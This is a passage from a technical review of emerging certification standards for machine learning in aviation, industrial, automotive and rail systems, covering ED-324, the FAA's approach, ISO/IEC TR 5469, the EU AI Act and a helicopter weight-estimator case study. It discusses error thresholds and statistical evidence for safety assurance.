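ED-324 is meant to become an accepted means of compliance, as DO-178C is for ordinary software. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish it in June 2026. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. By April 2026 the target had moved to the third quarter, and EUROCAE reported that the working group had resolved every comment from members who had refused to concur. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that the standard was still unpublished on 2 October. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a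 target of 31 December 2026.

The 2025 draft standard covers models in aircraft and air traffic systems, but only those that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service. Developers can use it only if the hazard assessment calls for level C or lower, or the equivalent grades for ground equipment. It leaves information security and human factors to separate reports.

Early users will also have to work without examples. EUROCAE plans to publish the use cases and supporting information in June 2027, six months after the standard. This is inconvenient because the draft states objectives and leaves developers to work out how to meet them.

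### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA started from applications rather than a general framework. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* keeps existing methods where they work and introduces AI in less critical functions first. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and limits the first approvals to frozen models. It also warns against personifying AI, so that responsibility stays with the people who design the system.

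When existing methods do not work, the FAA and the applicant agree on new ones in a document called an issue paper. For its network that recommends cruising altitudes, Collins Aerospace submitted test results and descriptions of the design, ODD, data and training. The resulting agreement covers only that network, though other applicants may learn from it.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on the development process rather than on the deployed model. The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of the model and show that the deployed system meets them. The examples here are invented for the runway network:

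| Characteristic | Meaning | Example requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the answers in the modelling data | Within 2 metres of the labelled position |
| Behaviour | Output inside and outside the ODD | A position in clear daylight, a warning in snow |
| Expected error | Statistical error on new inputs | No more than 2% of runways missed |
| Level of confidence | How good the calculated output is, in statistical terms | 99% confidence in the 2% limit |
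| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes slightly | No more than 1 metre when each pixel changes by two brightness steps |
| Data completeness | Coverage of the valid inputs by the modelling data | Images from every permitted distance and height |

The FAA has a point, because a team can document every step of a careful process and still produce a poor network. Measurements of the finished network are the only direct evidence of its quality. But these measurements depend on the data, so an applicant will also need evidence of how the data was selected and labelled.

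The FAA's list defines unintended behaviour too narrowly, as a model's output outside the ODD, and treats all output inside the ODD as intended. If a network relied on dry grass to find runways, its mistakes on runways with green grass would count as intended behaviour as long as the ODD included green grass. Those mistakes would still raise the expected error, but only if the test set contained enough such runways.

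The FAA's approach has not yet produced detailed certification rules. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report from the US transport department's library, evaluates current verification and validation methods. It was published in June 2026, but the research ended in September 2024.

### Industrial systems, cars and trains

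The main document for industrial safety systems is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. According to TR 5469, established functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The document combines a technology class with a usage level to show where AI might still be acceptable.

A technology's class depends on whether existing standards can be applied to it. Developers can build and review a Class I technology under those standards. A Class II technology does not fully fit the standards, but developers can identify the properties it needs and methods for achieving those properties. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of properties and methods. A simple model of a well-understood physical relationship might belong to Class I, while a network that recognises people in camera images would be in Class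 II at best.

The usage level depends on what the AI can affect:

- At level A, it is part of the safety-related system.
- At level B, developers use it only to build that system.
- At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- At level D, separation and other controls prevent it from affecting the safety function.

Levels A and B are each subdivided by whether the AI can make decisions automatically. These usage levels are unrelated to the software levels in aviation, which use the same letters.

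For a technology that cannot meet existing standards directly, TR 5469 divides the work into acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data, and producing outputs. For each application, developers choose the properties that matter at each stage and derive acceptance criteria from them. The report therefore provides a method for finding criteria rather than the criteria themselves.

Ladkin (2024) argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that TR 5469 describes AI systems too narrowly. The report divides an AI system into a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to draw conclusions. It suggests that developers can often check the algorithm like ordinary software, because the algorithm itself has no functional-safety role.

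Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control. In the 1990s NASA flew an MD-11 airliner using only its engines to steer, after a 1989 accident in which a similar aircraft lost its flight controls. Pilots moved the controls as usual, and a neural network translated their commands into thrust changes and kept adapting in flight. The controller contains the network and commands the engines, instead of querying a model and returning a prediction, and it can cause an accident by itself.

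The criticism is strongest for networks that keep learning. A frozen runway network fits the report's description quite well, with the weights as the model and the loops that multiply and add as the algorithm. The MD-11's controller could be divided the same way, but then the algorithm would include the code that changes the weights in flight, which has a very large role in safety. Ladkin also complains that the report defines neither term. The published edition does define "AI model", as a representation of a system or process, but its list of terms omits "algorithm".

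Ladkin proposes judging a model by how precise its subject is, how accurate its answers are and whether it can give a chain of reasoning for them. Engineers would also identify every query that the rest of the system can send to the model, and show that its answers are accurate. This is a useful way to think about an ODD, although for camera images engineers would again face the problem of listing all the possible inputs.

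TR 5469 is guidance and contains no requirements, though Ladkin notes that courts may still treat such documents as evidence of good professional practice. Its successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Voting on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

For the car industry, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to supplement ISO 26262 and the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448. It covers safety requirements for AI, data, testing, the safety argument and monitoring on the road, but manufacturers still have to set the acceptable error rate for each function. For railways, the two standards from Germany's safe.trAIn project are a starting point, but they do not bind authorities because they are the project's own.

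### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. As adopted, the Act applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to uses such as safety components in road traffic management and energy supply, and from 2 August 2027 to AI safety components in products such as lifts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The 2024 dates may therefore no longer apply, and manufacturers can check the current consolidated text.

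The Act's dates apply less directly to aircraft, trains and cars, because the Act amends each sector's laws so that future rules take the high-risk requirements into account. Article 108 does this for aviation, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore meet the Act's requirements mainly through aviation rules, whenever those rules take effect.

### Seven criteria and who sets the numbers

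The aviation and industrial documents cover much the same ground. The last column shows whether a threshold already exists or the applicant must propose one:

| Criterion | EASA concept paper | ED-324 draft | FAA expectations | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and ODD | Declared operating conditions and performance measures | Validated requirements for the constituent | Required behaviour inside and outside the ODD | Properties chosen for each application | Applicant proposes, from the system's safety target |
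| Data | Complete, accurate and correctly labelled | Controlled collection, preparation and division into sets | Coverage of all valid inputs | Data linked to the hazard analysis | Applicant proposes |
| Generalisation | Quantified bounds and independent tests | Requirements met on unseen data | Expected error and confidence | Statistical evaluation | Applicant proposes both the error and the confidence |
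| Robustness | Small disturbances and adverse conditions | Robustness and stability requirements | Sensitivity limit | Robust training and resistance to attack | Applicant proposes |
| Implementation | No loss of performance in conversion | Performance preserved, then DO-178C or DO-254 | Evidence about the deployed system | Existing software methods where they fit | DO-178C sets statement coverage at level C; applicant proposes the permitted difference in outputs |
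| Explanation | Separate objectives for developers and users | Human factors in a separate report | People can understand or oversee decisions | Transparency treated as a risk factor | None; it depends on the audience |
| Monitoring in service | Recording and checks for drift and degraded performance | Frozen models only | Frozen models only at first | Monitoring and incident feedback | Applicant proposes alarm limits |

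The only fixed figure for the software is for structural coverage, which a network can achieve with a single test. Targets for the aircraft function, such as 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure condition, still apply, but somebody has to convert them into limits for the network.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts the lack of verifiable risk thresholds in AI governance with the exact methods of aviation standards, but it overstates the difference, because DO-178C does not set a failure rate for software either. Still, the case for certifying a neural network must rely more on its measured error rate than the case for certifying readable code does, so the choice of threshold matters more.

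The permitted error rate should depend on how a network is used. Missing 2% of runways may be acceptable in a display that pilots use as a backup, but unacceptable in an automatic landing system. If applicants propose a threshold after measuring their network, they may choose one it already meets. An authority can guard against this by requiring them to derive the threshold from the aircraft's safety target before the final test, as in Pai's calculation for "No Entry" signs. TÜV AUSTRIA's audit catalogue similarly requires a statistical definition of the application domain, a minimum performance based on risk, and tests on independently sampled data.

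### A helicopter weight estimator

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche et al., 2026) applies much of this process to one component. Helicopters have no onboard weight sensor, so operators add up the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and load, and deliberately err on the heavy side. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and show how much life mechanical parts have left.

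The network estimates the weight at takeoff from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power. It reads 25 sets of values at half-second intervals. Valot and colleagues assume that a safety assessment would assign it level C. Their results cover mainly the second half of the W:

| Criterion | Requirement | Result | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | Mark the output invalid when inputs fall outside the permitted ranges | Rules specified | Detection of unfamiliar inputs inside those ranges |
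| Performance | Average error below 3% of maximum takeoff weight; at least 80% of the variation in weight explained | 1.9% and 84.9% | A limit on the error at any one takeoff |
| Generalisation | With 99% confidence, average error below 3.15% and at least 76% of variation explained | Below 2% and above 82.8% | Conditions that differ from the test data |
| Numerical stability | The smallest representable change in the inputs moves the output by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Met statistically in two number formats | Proof for every input |
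| Robustness | No calculation exceeds its permitted range | Shown by interval bound propagation | Noisy or faulty sensors |
| Implementation | Outputs identical to the trained model's | Met in 8 of 9 configurations on the test set | Inputs outside the test set |
| Timing | Less than 1 millisecond | Measured on two avionics processors | Worst-case execution time |
| Explanation | None stated | None | What pilots and the authority need |
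| Monitoring in service | Recording included in the software design | Not assessed | Methods and alarm limits |

The original design contained a memory cell whose values could grow without limit, so nobody could prove that they would fit the computer's number format. Valot and colleagues replaced the cell's functions with ones that keep each value between 0 and 1. This made the proof possible and avoided slow calculations, but it changed the model, which may need more training to meet its accuracy requirement. Only one configuration failed to match the trained model. It used a processor instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding step, and turning that instruction off fixed the mismatch.

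They also store the weights separately from the code, as a "parameter data item", DO-178C's existing category for data that changes a program's behaviour without changing the program. Developers can then retrain the network and replace the weights without repeating all the work on the code, provided the new weights stay within stated limits, but they would still have to repeat the tests of the network's performance.

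The evidence about safety is weaker. An average can hide rare, large errors. If one takeoff in 1,000 were wrong by 500 kilograms, it would add only half a kilogram to the average error. The test set has 2,110 samples, more than the 1,811 that Valot and colleagues calculate they need to estimate the average. But even if none had a dangerous error, the 3/*n* rule would show only that such errors affect no more than about one takeoff in 700. If a dangerous error were a major failure condition, and the helicopter took off once per flight hour, showing a rate of at most 10⁻⁵ per flight hour would take about 300,000 samples with no dangerous errors.

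The 3% limit also has no stated connection to a hazard. Valot and colleagues wrote the requirements after the team's earlier work had reported the model's performance. The limit may be reasonable, but an authority would want to know how a terrain warning behaves when the estimated weight is off by 3% or more.

"Robustness" is narrower here than in EASA's guidance. The proof rules out numerical overflow, but a worn or badly calibrated sensor could produce values that are wrong but within range. The system design includes a second learned model to detect unfamiliar inputs. That model uses unsupervised learning, which is within the scope of the proposed European rules, NPA 2025-07, but outside that of ED-324, the standard for meeting them. A manufacturer could therefore have a standard for only part of the system the rules cover.

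### The ceiling at level C

The committee behind ED-324 says the ceiling protects against the uncertainties of a new technology. EASA gives similar reasons for initially excluding levels A and B: there is little operational experience and no accepted way to provide the necessary assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which works by consensus, could not agree on guidance for the higher levels. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that conventional methods can support some learned components, such as a runway-sign classifier, up to level C but not above it.

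There is also a statistical reason for this limit: testing before service can demonstrate the failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour required for level C, at some expense, but not the 10⁻⁷ required for level B. The draft would be more convincing if it required applicants to carry out the level C test.

A critic could reply that the standard leaves out the functions for which developers most need one. A system that steers an aircraft along the runway while the pilots are unconscious could need level A, and its developers would have no agreed substitute for traceability or coverage. They could put a conventional monitor around the network, as the UK Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) suggests, but only if the monitor's task is easier than the network's.

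Supporters expect experience at lower levels to help prepare for certification at higher ones. This may work for level B. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year with the same network, ten years without a failure would support a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Supporting level A's rate of 10⁻⁹ would take the same fleet 1,000 years, and any retraining would restart the count. Regulators can learn from service experience which mistakes developers make and which methods catch them, but that experience cannot by itself justify level A.

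The ceiling also applies equally to a collision-avoidance network with five physical inputs and to one that interprets camera images. The committee could reasonably raise it first for components with a complete specification and a checked proof, and keep it for perception until there is better evidence. As of August 2025, the committee planned instead to add more kinds of machine learning, such as reinforcement learning, in the second issue, and the announcement did not mention a higher assurance level.
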